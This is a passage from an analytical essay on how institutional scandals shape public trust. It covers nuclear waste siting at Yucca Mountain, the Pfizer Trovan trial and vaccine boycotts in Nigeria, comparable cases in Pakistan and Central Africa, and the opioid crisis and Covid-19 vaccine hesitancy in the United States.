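Paul Slovic and two colleagues at Decision Research tried to find out what lay behind the opposition. They reported the results in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) and in a longer chapter, *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1991). Between 1988 and early 1990, interviewers telephoned 3,334 people: 825 across the United States, 906 in Nevada, 801 in Southern California and 802 in Phoenix, Arizona. Between 72% and 84% of those approached took part, a high rate for a telephone survey.

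Before asking for opinions, the interviewers asked people to give the first six thoughts or images that came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository (called a "storage facility" in the Phoenix interviews). This word-association test was meant to capture feelings that people might not put into an argument. Respondents gave exactly 10,000 associations, which the researchers sorted into 13 broad categories.

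The two largest categories, negative consequences and negative concepts, made up 56% of the associations. The most common single answers were "dangerous", "danger", "death" and "pollution". Openly positive images made up 1%, and only 37 of the 10,000 answers were "safe". The associations also correlated with voting intentions. Among Nevadans who rated their first image very negative, 91% of those who gave a voting intention would vote against the repository, compared with 39% among those who rated their first image very positive.

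The opinion questions produced similar results. The median distance people gave as the closest they would be willing to live to a repository was 200 miles, twice that for a chemical-waste landfill. In the national sample, 68% disagreed that the Department of Energy could be trusted to disclose accidents or serious problems promptly and fully. In Nevada, 69% said they would vote against a repository at Yucca Mountain and 14% for it. By March 1991 the share against had risen to 80%.

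### Did the weapons sites cause the distrust?

Slovic and his colleagues blamed part of this hostility on the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had linked older fears of radioactivity to a real event. They also blamed the department's treatment of its own waste. Its weapons plants had leaked for decades, and cleaning them up was expected to cost more than $150 billion over 30 years. The best-known case was Hanford in Washington State. It had made two-thirds of the country's plutonium, according to the magazine VQR, and kept millions of gallons of waste in tanks. In 1990 the public learned that Hanford had also released large amounts of radiation in the 1940s and 1950s.

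This record would be a good reason to doubt the department's competence with civil waste, since the agency was the same and the task was similar. But the evidence that it affected opinion is circumstantial. The researchers don't report asking respondents what they knew about Hanford or the other weapons sites. Only 232 of the 10,000 associations concerned war, weapons or the military, and 32 were in the category for hostility to decision-makers and their methods. The researchers point out that people asked about nuclear war also gave images of death and contamination. That similarity is weak evidence of a common origin, because people might give such images for any deadly hazard.

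Nevadans' trust in the department fell between 1989 and 1991, just as the news about Hanford came out, which suggests that the news may have contributed. However, their trust in the NRC also fell, although the NRC had never run a weapons plant, while their trust in Nevada's governor and legislature rose. A quarrel between the state and the federal government would explain this pattern at least as well as the Hanford news. Congress had separated the regulation of nuclear energy from its promotion some fifteen years earlier, but Nevadans placed both the NRC and the department among the institutions they trusted least.

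### Why risk assessments did not persuade

The 1991 papers also explain why better calculations would not have settled the dispute. Nobody can watch a repository for thousands of years before deciding whether to accept it, so people have to judge the organisation that makes the forecast. If they distrust that organisation, they have little reason to believe its figures, however careful the work. The papers quote the engineer Chauncey Starr, who argued that acceptance of a risk depends more on confidence in its managers than on numerical estimates.

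The department also could not quickly earn back its credibility, because trust is easier to destroy than to create. Slovic and his colleagues called it naive to expect a new organisation chart and a promise of better science to win people over. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, had advised the department to admit uncertainty and stop promising to get everything right first time. Slovic and his colleagues doubted this advice because they thought such candour might increase alarm.

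The survey of Nevadans gives this argument some support:

| Could the department be trusted to disclose problems? | People who gave a voting intention | Would vote against Yucca Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 204 | 91.7% |
| Somewhat disagree | 118 | 85.6% |
| Neutral | 6 | 66.7% |
| Somewhat agree | 63 | 65.1% |
| Strongly agree | 21 | 33.3% |

Opposition falls steeply as trust rises. But of the 84 people who agreed at least somewhat that they could trust the department, 48 would still have voted against the repository. If everyone had answered as those 84 did, opposition would have dropped from 83% to 57%, still a majority. This estimate assumes that trust determined how people would vote, but some may have decided against the repository first and then thought worse of the department for promoting it.

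### Nevada's other reasons

Nevada had no nuclear power stations, so Congress was asking it to take waste from electricity used in other states. The other two finalists were Hanford, in Washington State, and a site in Texas. In 1987 the Speaker of the House of Representatives came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had one of the smallest delegations in Congress. Nevadans nicknamed the law the "Screw Nevada bill".

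People elsewhere also doubted that the choice was fair. In the national survey, 76% said a state that produced no high-level waste should not have to host a repository, and most considered a single national site the least fair of five options. A Nevadan could object on these grounds while fully trusting the department's engineers.

Self-interest must also have played some part, since few people want a waste site nearby. Only 273 of the 10,000 associations expressed a wish to keep the repository out of the speaker's own area, but people may prefer to give an interviewer a more public-spirited reason. In Nevada, 74% of respondents wanted the state to keep fighting even if it meant refusing federal benefits. This suggests that they were not just holding out for more compensation, although they gave up nothing by saying so in a telephone survey.

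People in every sample had much the same images of a repository, and the median distance they wanted to keep from one was 200 miles both nationally and in Nevada. Dread and distrust can therefore help explain why almost any state would have resisted a repository. They do not explain why Nevada in particular had to resist, which resulted from the vote in Congress.

In New Mexico, the department's poor reputation did not rule out an agreement with people who wanted the jobs and had some protection if its assurances proved wrong. The department runs the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant there, which has taken waste from the weapons programme since 1999. Science News' *A Supreme Court ruling on nuclear waste spotlights U.S. storage woes* mentions the plant as an existing underground site. Leaders in the nearby town of Carlsbad had sought the project. New Mexico had its own technical group to check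 the department's work, and federal law kept spent reactor fuel out.

### From outside review to consent

The first remedy was independent review. The 1987 law that singled out Yucca Mountain also created a board of outside scientists to examine the work there. In 1989 the department admitted it was dissatisfied with its own assessments and promised a fresh start under close outside scrutiny. Opposition in Nevada rose over the next 16 months or so. That was too short a time to judge the reform fairly, but in any case the reviewers could only check whether the site was safe and had no power to reopen the choice of Nevada.

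The department applied to the NRC for a construction licence in 2008 and tried to withdraw the application two years later, after Barack Obama became president. Patteson (2026), in *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*, puts spending on the site at more than $15 billion. In three successive budgets, Donald Trump's first administration asked for money to revive the project, but Congress refused each time.

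Obama had meanwhile appointed a Blue Ribbon Commission to find an alternative. It recommended consent-based siting, in which a government looks for communities willing to host a facility and negotiates terms with them. The department later gave 12 groups of universities and other organisations about $2 million each to work out how to do this, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

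Requiring a community's consent directly addresses the complaint about fairness. It can also reduce how much trust a project needs, because a community that can still say no does not have to take every assurance on faith.

Finland and Sweden are the usual models for siting a nuclear waste repository. Finnish law gave the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had reactors, a veto over a repository there, and its council voted in favour in 2000. In Sweden, protests against test drilling in the 1980s led the waste company to look for volunteers. Two northern municipalities rejected a repository in referendums, and the company left. Östhammar, home of the Forsmark nuclear power station, agreed, and the Swedish government approved a repository there in 2022.

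The comparison cannot show how much of this success came from consent. Both host communities knew the nuclear industry as a local employer, and companies owned by the power utilities, rather than a government weapons agency, ran the projects. Neither country ever built a nuclear bomb, so neither had a weapons site with a record like Hanford's. Progress has also been slow. According to *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026), no country had a permanent underground repository for commercial spent fuel as of November 2026.

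### US policy in 2026

American spent fuel and high-level waste are now stored at 80 sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor to bring in revenue. Larson reports that the government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments for failing to take the fuel away as it had promised, and that the volume of stored fuel should roughly double by 2048.

In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine the storage or disposal of waste with industries such as fuel manufacturing. Twenty-six states responded. In July the department named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as contenders and promised up to $50 billion of investment and nearly 25,000 jobs from a campus (*Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026). *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (Portuondo, 2026)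 reported that the prospect of such benefits was weakening political resistance to waste. Such a shift fits the self-interest explanation better than a theory of permanent stigma.

In Tennessee, the weapons programme even helped the state's case. Governor Bill Lee spoke proudly of Tennessee's part in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Many people around Oak Ridge, where much of that work took place, see the legacy as a source of expertise and jobs, but Grist's *Tennessee helped usher in the nuclear age* also describes residents who are furious at the prospect of a "nuclear waste area".

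A governor's support does not guarantee local consent, as West Virginia found. Its energy office offered four possible sites, including a flooded quarry near Harpers Ferry, without consulting residents or local officials. A newspaper obtained the proposal through a public records request, and the backlash was immediate, according to a Washington Post report republished in nuclear-news' *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (2026). Governor Patrick Morrisey first dismissed the story as "fake news". Days later, on 30 September, the state withdrew after he declared that it would not be a "dumping ground", according to The Intermountain's *W.Va. backs out of consideration for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus* (2026). The state government had given residents a new reason for distrust by keeping the plan from them, so they did not need memories of Hanford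 or fallout to object.

According to *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026), the department chose the three states in early December to start drafting host agreements. No state has yet signed a final agreement. Yucca Mountain remains the only site authorised by law as a candidate for a permanent repository, the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, so the new plan needs Congress to act. The White House has asked for changes that would let the department work with willing states, while Nevada's senators want to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently.

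The 1974 separation of nuclear regulation from promotion is now in doubt. In *How the NRC lost its independence*, E&E News reports that three serving officials said the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the Department of Energy or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. If they are right, communities deciding whether to host a campus will again have to rely on safety judgements that the project's promoter can influence.

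## The Pfizer drug trial in Kano and childhood vaccination in Nigeria

Slovic and his colleagues showed that Nevadans distrusted the Department of Energy, but they did not show that news about the weapons plants had caused the distrust. Economists studying Nigeria had a date on which bad news broke and a large group of people whom it concerned much less, both of which the Nevada researchers lacked. In December 2000 the Washington Post reported that children had died in a trial of an antibiotic, which Pfizer, an American company, had run in the northern city of Kano in 1996. Although the drug was not a vaccine, Muslim mothers then had fewer of their babies vaccinated than they probably would have otherwise, and in 2003 several northern states boycotted polio vaccination.

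### The trial and the settlement

The meningitis epidemic of 1996 was one of the worst in Nigeria's history. The economists Archibong and Annan (2023) report 109,580 cases and 11,717 deaths in *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*. Pfizer had tested its new antibiotic, Trovan, on adults but not on children, and saw the epidemic as a chance to do so. Its staff set up next to a Doctors Without Borders team at Kano's infectious diseases hospital and enrolled 200 sick children over two weeks. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, a standard treatment, though critics allege that Pfizer gave only about a third of the recommended ceftriaxone dose. Five children died after taking Trovan and six after taking ceftriaxone, and some survivors could no longer hear or walk.

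Pfizer maintains that meningitis caused the deaths. It also says that Nigerian nurses explained the study to parents in Hausa, the local language, that the parents agreed, and that Trovan saved lives, according to *In this Nigerian city, Pfizer phobia looms over the vaccine rollout* (2021), a Washington Post report republished in The Day. The death toll is compatible with this account, since 5.5% of the children in the trial died, about half the rate in the epidemic as a whole. But the epidemic's toll presumably includes people who never reached a hospital, and a weak dose of ceftriaxone would have made Trovan look better by comparison. US regulators never approved Trovan for children, and European regulators banned it altogether.

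The complaint about consent does not depend on what killed the children. Parents said nobody had told them about an experiment. Doctors Without Borders' *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials* explains that many thought they were getting the usual medicine from the organization, whose team was treating children with an approved antibiotic. African Arguments' *Nigeria* reports that the Washington Post found that Pfizer's proof of ethical approval appeared to be false and back-dated. A panel of Nigerian medical experts called the study "an illegal trial of an unregistered drug".

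Kano State sued Pfizer in 2007, and two years later the company settled for up to $75 million while denying wrongdoing. It promised up to $35 million for the trial's participants, $30 million for health projects in the state and $10 million towards the state's legal costs.

### The polio boycott

In 2001, soon after the disclosure, Muslim religious leaders led protests across the north, claiming that Pfizer and "the West" were trying to kill Muslims with medicines. Suspicion then spread to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a group of organisations that includes the World Health Organization. In 2003 the leaders organised a boycott of its vaccination campaigns, amid rumours that the polio vaccine contained HIV and would make girls infertile. Archibong and Annan count five states that took part, while the Washington Post counted three.

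*What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) describes how official reassurance failed. In October 2003 the federal government appointed a committee that sent vaccine samples abroad for testing. The Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, a leading opponent of the vaccine, rejected the committee's report, saying the committee had too few Muslim members. The government then appointed a second committee that included members of another Muslim organisation, and the council demanded seats for its own nominees. By January 2004 polio had risen by 30%, but Kano's government still argued that losing a few children to polio was "a lesser of two evils" if the vaccine might leave huge numbers of girls infertile. The boycott lasted more than a year. Polio returned to 20 countries that had eliminated it, according to *From Intense Rejection to Advocacy*.

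The trial and the polio vaccine were linked mostly by the institutions behind them, since the vaccine was not a Pfizer product. One boycott leader, quoted in *Controversial Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana*, recalled "the Pfizer scandal, when our people were used as guinea pigs", and said that the federal health ministry and UN agencies had approved the trial. A farmer in Kano said in 2005, "We cannot trust the white man or our federal government". People who thought this way had little reason to trust a safety report from a federal committee.

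The boycott had other causes too, some of them in the vaccination programme's own record. Ghinai, Willott and colleagues (2013), in *Listening to the rumours*, note that 70% of parents in Kano believed that the polio vaccine protected against every childhood disease, including malaria. They lost confidence when vaccinated children fell ill anyway. Parents also wondered why outsiders were so keen to give away polio drops when local clinics lacked the means to treat more pressing illnesses. This distrust was justified, although nobody had deliberately created the false expectations. Some people also already suspected that vaccination was a way of enforcing the government's policy, introduced in the 1980s, of no more than four children per woman.

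### How Archibong and Annan estimated the effect

The boycott had many causes, so it alone cannot show how much the trial affected vaccination. Archibong and Annan therefore used household surveys in which Nigerian mothers had reported their children's vaccinations. They applied difference-in-differences, with Muslim mothers as the affected group and non-Muslim mothers as the comparison group. Muslim mothers counted as affected because the victims were Muslim and Muslim leaders led the campaign against vaccines.

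In their main comparison, Archibong and Annan compared children born after 2000, whose mothers could have read or heard about the trial when their babies were due for vaccination, with children born before 1996, whose mothers could not have. They left out children born in between because word may have spread through mosques and families before any newspaper printed it, and treating those children as unaffected would have made any real effect look smaller.

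The tuberculosis vaccination rate among Muslim mothers' children fell from 43.3% for those born before 2000 to 30.8% for those born afterwards, a drop of 12.5 percentage points. Among other children, it rose by 5.4 points. These raw averages give a rough first difference-in-differences estimate: a fall of 17.9 points relative to other children.

That figure is much too high, because it includes every way in which the poorer, mainly Muslim north fell behind the rest of the country. To remove such influences, Archibong and Annan estimated an equation of this form:

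vaccinated = *β* × Muslim + *γ* × (Muslim × born after 2000) + controls.

"Muslim" is 1 for a Muslim mother and 0 for anyone else. *β* is the gap between the two groups before the disclosure, and *γ*, the effect of interest, is how much that gap changed afterwards. The controls cover the mother's age and education, lasting differences between districts, and anything that affected a whole state in a particular year, such as a vaccine shortage. In effect, the equation compares Muslim and non-Muslim mothers in the same state whose babies were born in the same year.

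| Vaccine | Muslim mothers' children, before and after | Other children, before and after | Simple difference-in-differences | Estimate with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 43.3% → 30.8% | 68.5% → 73.9% | −17.9 points | −6.7 points |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus | 41.3% → 30.4% | 65.9% → 71.4% | −16.4 points | −5.9 points |
| Polio | 47.3% → 59.1% | 68.4% → 78.7% | +1.5 points | −4.0 points |
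| Measles | 31.5% → 24.5% | 50.9% → 54.2% | −10.3 points | −5.3 points |

All four final estimates are statistically significant, and they amount to between 8% and 17% of Muslim children's earlier vaccination rates. (The "before" averages count all births before 2000, so they include some children whom the final estimates leave out.) Polio vaccination rose in both groups, so the polio estimate means that it rose less among Muslims than it would have without the scandal. The boycott targeted the polio vaccine, yet the effect on polio vaccination was the smallest, probably because vaccinators kept coming back with polio drops and a child needed only one dose to count as vaccinated.

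The size of the estimated effect depends on the details of the method. An earlier version of the study, published by the Brookings Institution as *We are not guinea pigs*, estimated falls of 9.1 points for tuberculosis, 8.9 for diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus, 5.1 for polio and 8.6 for measles. The later estimates also show falls, but they are between a fifth and two-fifths smaller. They also rely on mothers' own reports, so if the scandal made some Muslim mothers unwilling to admit that they had vaccinated a child, the true effect is smaller still.

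Archibong and Annan also checked whether vaccination in the two groups had moved in parallel before the trial. Among children born before the trial, the gap between Muslims and others, after controls, fluctuated around zero with no clear trend. This is reassuring, but the check covers only births from 1985 to 1990, because the surveys have no vaccination data for children born from 1991 to 1997. The two groups could have begun to diverge undetected in the mid-1990s. However, a gradual divergence would not explain the sudden drop right after the disclosure. The low point came among children born in 2001 for three of the vaccines and in 2002 for polio.

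### Educated mothers and Muslim minorities

Among children of Muslim mothers with some schooling, vaccination fell by 5.9 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the vaccine. Among children of Muslim mothers with no schooling, the falls were smaller and not statistically significant. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that education protects people from health scares. Archibong and Annan attribute the difference to educated mothers being more likely to read the news. If so, these mothers were reacting to a true report about the trial as well as to false rumours about infertility. Vaccination among their children also had more room to fall, since about 75% had received the tuberculosis vaccine, compared with 25% of the children of mothers with no schooling.

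The second pattern is that vaccination of Muslim mothers' children fell by 5.9 to 7.9 points in districts where Muslims were at most half of the population, while the estimated effect in mostly Muslim districts was close to zero. Archibong and Annan suggest that Muslims who live among people of other faiths rely more on their religious leaders, who were warning against vaccines. In later opinion surveys, Muslims in such districts attended services more often than their non-Muslim neighbours and were less likely to think religious leaders corrupt. But those surveys began in 2003, so they cannot show whether these differences existed before the scandal.

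The method may also produce this pattern. About 99% of people in Kano State are Muslim, so there are hardly any non-Muslim mothers to compare with Muslim ones, and the controls remove any statewide fall in vaccination. The estimates therefore come mainly from religiously mixed places, many of them far from the trial and the boycott. In a mostly Muslim district, the estimated effect could be near zero either because parents ignored the news or because nearly all of them reacted to it. The study probably misses much of what happened in Kano itself.

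Both patterns are also less certain than the main result. Archibong and Annan report that the difference between the two kinds of district is statistically significant, but a rough calculation from their published margins of error does not confirm this. By the same calculation, the differences by education could easily be due to chance.

### Why other health care held up

Muslim mothers were as likely as before to see a nurse or midwife during pregnancy, and no more likely to use a traditional birth attendant. Stunting among their children fell by 5.3 points relative to other children. These results count against the idea that health care in general got worse for Muslims after 2000, since that should have affected more than vaccination.

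The one exception was visits to a doctor during pregnancy, which fell by 5 points. Archibong and Annan attribute this to doctors leaving the poorer north. Distrust of doctors seems less likely, because the fall came almost entirely from mothers with no schooling, while the fall in vaccination was clearest among educated mothers.

Mothers may have singled out vaccines because religious leaders did, or because vaccinators were more likely than local midwives to have foreign backing and offer free medicine for children. Some people also misremembered the trial. A Nigerian parent quoted in *A Systematic Review of Factors That Influence Parents' Views and Practices* thought the Kano researchers had been testing a meningitis vaccine, which made the trial seem much more closely connected to routine vaccination than it was. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

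### What else changed for Muslims after 2000

Any event that affected Muslims but not their neighbours in the same state could be mistaken for an effect of the disclosure. Two other explanations are possible, but neither fits the timing and location of the fall in vaccination especially well. Twelve northern states extended Islamic law to criminal cases in the early 2000s, which sharpened religious divisions and may have given clerics more influence over families. But many of the districts with a Muslim minority, where the effect was largest, are in central and southern states that did not do this. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the American wars that followed may have made Muslims everywhere more suspicious of Western organisations. But babies should receive the tuberculosis vaccine at or near birth, so most of those born in 2001 were due for it before September.

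Use of modern health services in the north was also falling long before the Washington Post reported on the trial. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* cites figures from Jegede showing a drop from 18% in 1990 to 11% in 1999 and 8% in 2003. The comparison within states should remove most of the effect of this decline. The disclosure therefore remains the best explanation for the sudden fall in vaccination among Muslims in mixed areas, but it cannot be the main reason vaccination was so low across the north.

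### The news and the leaders who used it

Religious leaders took up the story within months, so the study measures the combined effect of the disclosure and their use of it. Vaccination reached its low point before the 2003 boycott, so the boycott cannot be the only cause, but that low point came during or after the 2001 protests, which clerics led. The effect was stronger among educated mothers, which suggests that the news had an effect of its own. Religious leaders seem to have contributed too, since the effect was also stronger among Muslim minorities. Among children born in 2012, vaccination was lower for Muslims in places with high trust in religious leaders, by 16 points for tuberculosis, though such places may differ in many other ways.

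Kenya is a rough comparison. In 2015 the country's Catholic bishops called for a boycott of a polio vaccine, with much the same claim that it would cause infertility, but the call failed. The Kenyan study cites the Trovan trial as a major reason why the Nigerian boycott succeeded, along with the north's low use of health services and suspicion of the population policy. Two countries are too few to show which of these mattered most. But the failure in Kenya suggests that a leader's call has more effect on people who already have a reason to be suspicious.

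The boycott ended only after federal officials worked with local religious leaders to show that the vaccine was safe. Later programmes recruited Muslim clerics as advocates, and Nigeria was free of polio by 2020. But in 2021, some people in Kano still cited the Pfizer trial as their reason for refusing Covid-19 vaccines.

In Pakistan, too, hostile leaders used a true story to discredit vaccinators. In 2011 the CIA used a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover while trying to obtain DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The Guardian revealed the ruse that July, and the Pakistani Taliban used it to argue that vaccinators were spies. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) compared 18,795 children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with more or less support for Islamist parties. Each standard deviation of extra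 support (a typical difference between districts) went with a further fall of 5.8 percentage points in polio vaccination and 5.4 in measles vaccination. Vaccination rates declined by 23% to 39% in districts near the top of the range relative to those near the bottom. The study counted only vaccinations that an interviewer had seen on a card, so false reports are less of a concern than in Nigeria. Polio vaccination fell by about 3 points more among girls than among boys, as one would expect if parents believed the rumour that the vaccine sterilised girls. Parents in strongly Islamist districts also consulted trained doctors less often, perhaps because the CIA had employed a real doctor and real health workers.

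Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's results suggest that the propaganda caused much of the fall in vaccination. Mainstream media covered the ruse well, but vaccination fell mainly in districts where many people did not follow or trust those media and relied on clerics or word of mouth. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that groups with a motive to sow mistrust can magnify events that cast doubt on vaccines. The effect was weaker among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators began carrying religious rulings in favour of vaccines.

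### How long distrust of medicine can last

In Central Africa, distrust seems to have lasted for generations. Between 1921 and 1956, French military teams examined millions of villagers for sleeping sickness, often at gunpoint, and injected them with drugs that could cause blindness, gangrene or death. In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, Lowes and Montero (2021) compared areas that the teams had visited more and less often, because there were no surveys from before the campaigns to allow a difference-in-differences analysis. Fifteen years of visits, the average, were associated with a completed childhood vaccination rate 5.8 percentage points lower, against an average of 53%. Refusals of a free blood test were 5.4 points higher, against an average of 4.8%. Since the teams may have chosen where to go for reasons related to trust, Lowes and Montero also used differences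 in soil. Women who soaked cassava by rivers met more of the flies that carry the disease, so areas better suited to cassava than to millet received more visits. Estimates based only on these soil differences were larger, at 12.6 points for vaccination, though with a wide margin of error, and 8.2 points for refusals. In a strip of Cameroon that the British had ruled without such campaigns, the soil made no difference to vaccination or refusals.

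As in Nigeria, the distrust was specific. People in heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, police and local government as much as people elsewhere did, and World Bank projects there received lower ratings only if they concerned health. Families probably passed the distrust on. In Cameroon, the experience of a person's own ethnic group predicted refusal of a blood test about twice as strongly as the experience of other groups living nearby, although the difference could be due to chance. The Eton people, in the centre of the country, have a song about how much the injections hurt.

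## Opioids, Covid-19 vaccines and later vaccination in the United States

Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin helped to start an epidemic of opioid addiction in the United States in the late 1990s, and in 2021 many Americans refused Covid-19 vaccines. The opioid scandal may have contributed to the refusals, as the Kano trial did in Nigeria, but no published study seems to have isolated such an effect. There is better evidence that the dispute over Covid-19 vaccines changed opinions of other vaccines, moving Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

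### OxyContin and its regulator

Before Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996, American doctors mostly kept opioids for patients who had cancer or were dying, because the drugs are addictive. Purdue wanted to sell OxyContin for other chronic pain, a much larger market. *Republican Support and Economic Hardship* (Arteaga and Barone, 2025) uses company records from later lawsuits to describe how Purdue entered that market. Purdue falsely claimed that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted, and it paid its sales representatives bonuses that were on average larger than their salaries. By 2022, opioid overdoses, including those from heroin and fentanyl, had killed more than 700,000 Americans.

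The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves both medicines and vaccines, also handled opioids badly. In *The Opioid Epidemic and Vaccine Hesitancy* (Legal Planet, July 2021), the law professor Dan Farber writes that a Purdue executive had a private channel to the FDA official who was drafting OxyContin's approval. The official took a well-paid job at Purdue a year after leaving the agency. In 2002 the FDA asked ten outside experts what to do about the growing opioid problem. Eight of them came from the industry, and the panel advised against taking action.

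Farber suggests that a reasonable person in a town with many overdoses might conclude that drug companies don't care about their customers' health and that regulators won't stop them. That person would have had reason to doubt Covid-19 vaccines when the same industry and agency vouched for them. Farber still thinks the vaccines deserved more trust than OxyContin, because scientists around the world scrutinised the trials and several countries approved the vaccines independently. Such outside checks are a good reason to give less weight to the past record of the industry and its regulator.

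Purdue made no vaccines, so opioids and Covid-19 vaccines were linked mostly through the regulator and the industry as a whole. The exception was Johnson & Johnson, which supplied one of the first three Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. In August 2019 an Oklahoma judge had ordered it to pay $572 million for its part in the state's opioid epidemic, though a higher court overturned the ruling in 2021. If distrust follows the firm, families who had suffered from opioids should have avoided its vaccine more than Pfizer's or Moderna's. But regulators paused use of the vaccine in April 2021 because of rare blood clots, which gave everyone another reason to avoid it.

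### Evidence that opioids affected trust in vaccines

Farber points out that resistance to vaccination was high in the poor, rural areas where opioids had done the most harm. He gives no figures and accepts that many factors contributed.

Interviews provide some support. In *A Qualitative Analysis of Focus Group Insights*, Americans linked their vaccine decisions to their trust in political and medical institutions, and worried that the opioid crisis and the pandemic had made misinformation and inequality worse. In a Canadian study, *Identifying barriers and facilitators to COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, 27 of 78 people who used drugs mentioned distrust of the government or the health system. One complained that the government had acted quickly on Covid-19 but slowly on opioids. But these grievances are mostly about government neglect and contempt from hospital staff, rather than a drug company's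 false safety claims.

The Ford School of Public Policy's *Distrust in U.S. healthcare system fuels COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (2024) summarises 137 other interviews, from early 2021. People objected to high costs, poor insurance and opaque practices. Some opponents of vaccination cited the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Opioids are not among the grievances in the summary, which suggests that they were not the main complaint.

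A national survey from April 2025 shows that Americans connect drug companies with the overdose crisis. In *Public Views About Opioid Overdose and People With Opioid Use Disorder*, McGinty, Gutkind and colleagues (2026) asked 1,552 Black and white adults how much responsibility various groups should have for reducing overdose deaths. Of these adults, 73% said drug companies should have a lot or a great deal, and 81% said the same of people who use opioids. Among respondents who had experienced addiction or overdose, personally or through someone they knew, 76% held drug companies responsible, compared with 68% of other respondents. This difference fits the hypothesis, which requires the people closest to the crisis to be the hardest on the industry.

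But the survey did not ask who had caused the crisis, although HealthDay (2026) reported the answers as blame. People may expect rich companies to help solve a problem regardless of who caused it. McGinty suggested in a press release that coverage of lawsuits may have made people think more about drug companies. People may therefore have answered differently if asked when the vaccines arrived.

In the survey, 83% of liberals but only 66% of conservatives said drug companies bore much of the responsibility for overdoses. Yet in a 2025 poll by the health-research organisation KFF, 69% of Democrats trusted drug companies for information about vaccines, compared with 39% of Republicans. The left held the industry more responsible for overdoses but also trusted it more on vaccines, which fits poorly with the hypothesis. Opioids may still have lowered trust among some people in both parties, but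 they cannot easily explain the gap between the parties.

The timing does not fit well either. In August 2019 the drug industry had its worst rating since Gallup began asking in 2001, with 27% of Americans positive and 58% negative. Gallup mentioned the opioid crisis as one possible reason, along with high prices and lobbying. But Gallup's *Retail, Pharmaceutical Industries Slip in Public Esteem* reports that Republicans' positive ratings, which had averaged 37% from 2001 to 2019, rose to 45% in 2020, when drug companies were working with the Trump administration on vaccines. They fell to 26% in 2022 and 13% in 2023, while leading conservatives were criticising the industry and the vaccines. Republicans' opinion of the industry therefore fell mostly after the vaccines were introduced, more than 20 years after the launch of OxyContin. The dispute over vaccines probably lowered their trust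 in drug companies more than opioids did.

People can also distrust drug companies and still accept vaccines. According to KFF, parents trust paediatricians most for information about vaccines and drug companies far less, so many may accept a doctor's advice about a product whose maker they distrust. In *US Nationwide Polling* (2026), a survey of 8,040 adults, 37% of people with doubts about vaccination gave distrust of drug companies as a reason. More mentioned side effects (54%) or long-term health effects (47%).

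### Party, income and access to care

Poverty could explain the regional overlap even if Purdue's reputation had no effect, because a poor county with few doctors could have both many overdoses and few vaccinations. ICPSR's *Socio-economic structural factors make residents of certain US counties more vulnerable* (2024) describes a study that linked overdose deaths to county measures of disadvantage such as poverty, unemployment and health insurance coverage. People without insurance or a nearby clinic may also find it harder to get vaccinated. In a KFF poll described in HAP's *America's 'Malleable Middle' on Vaccine Misinformation* (2026), people with no trusted health provider were more likely to believe common vaccine myths.

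Party is a more complicated rival explanation, because the opioid crisis itself seems to have changed how people voted. Arteaga and Barone used Purdue's sales plan as a natural experiment. The company first promoted OxyContin for cancer pain and then for other kinds of pain in the same places, so an area's cancer death rate in 1996 indicates how heavily Purdue marketed the drug there. Before 1996, cancer death rates did not predict changes in drug deaths or voting, but afterwards they did. An area with a cancer death rate one standard deviation higher had 0.75 more opioid doses per person in 2012, about half the earlier average. By 2020 it also had more people on food assistance and disability benefits, and its Republican vote share in House of Representatives elections was 4.6 percentage points higher.

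The opioid crisis could lower confidence in vaccines by moving voters to the Republican Party, even if OxyContin's record made no one distrust vaccines. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. In a KFF poll that The Independent reported in 2025, 87% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans were at least somewhat confident that Covid-19 vaccines were safe, a gap of 57 points. Suppose that the crisis led 4.6% of an area's voters to switch from Democrat to Republican, and that they then adopted their new party's typical opinion of the vaccines. The share of the area's voters who were confident would fall by about 2.6 points (0.046 × 57).

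This also makes ordinary comparisons between counties hard to interpret. If researchers compare only counties with the same income and voting record, they remove some of the effect of opioids along with the common causes. But if they ignore income and voting, they attribute to opioids the effects of every other difference between poor Republican counties and rich Democratic ones.

Arteaga and Barone did not study vaccination, but their method could test this better. Researchers could check whether areas with more cancer deaths in 1996 had lower Covid-19 vaccination rates in 2021, and whether their childhood vaccination rates had been similar to those elsewhere before OxyContin. They would also need pre-pandemic local data on trust in drug companies, to separate distrust from voting and hardship. Arteaga, Barone and Claassen (2025) found in *Demographic Divergence* that by 2020 population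 growth was 2.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure to the epidemic, mostly because of slower growth among people aged 18 to 44. This left an older population, which had more reason to accept a vaccine because Covid-19 was more dangerous to them, and that could hide an effect of distrust.

### From Covid-19 vaccines to other vaccines

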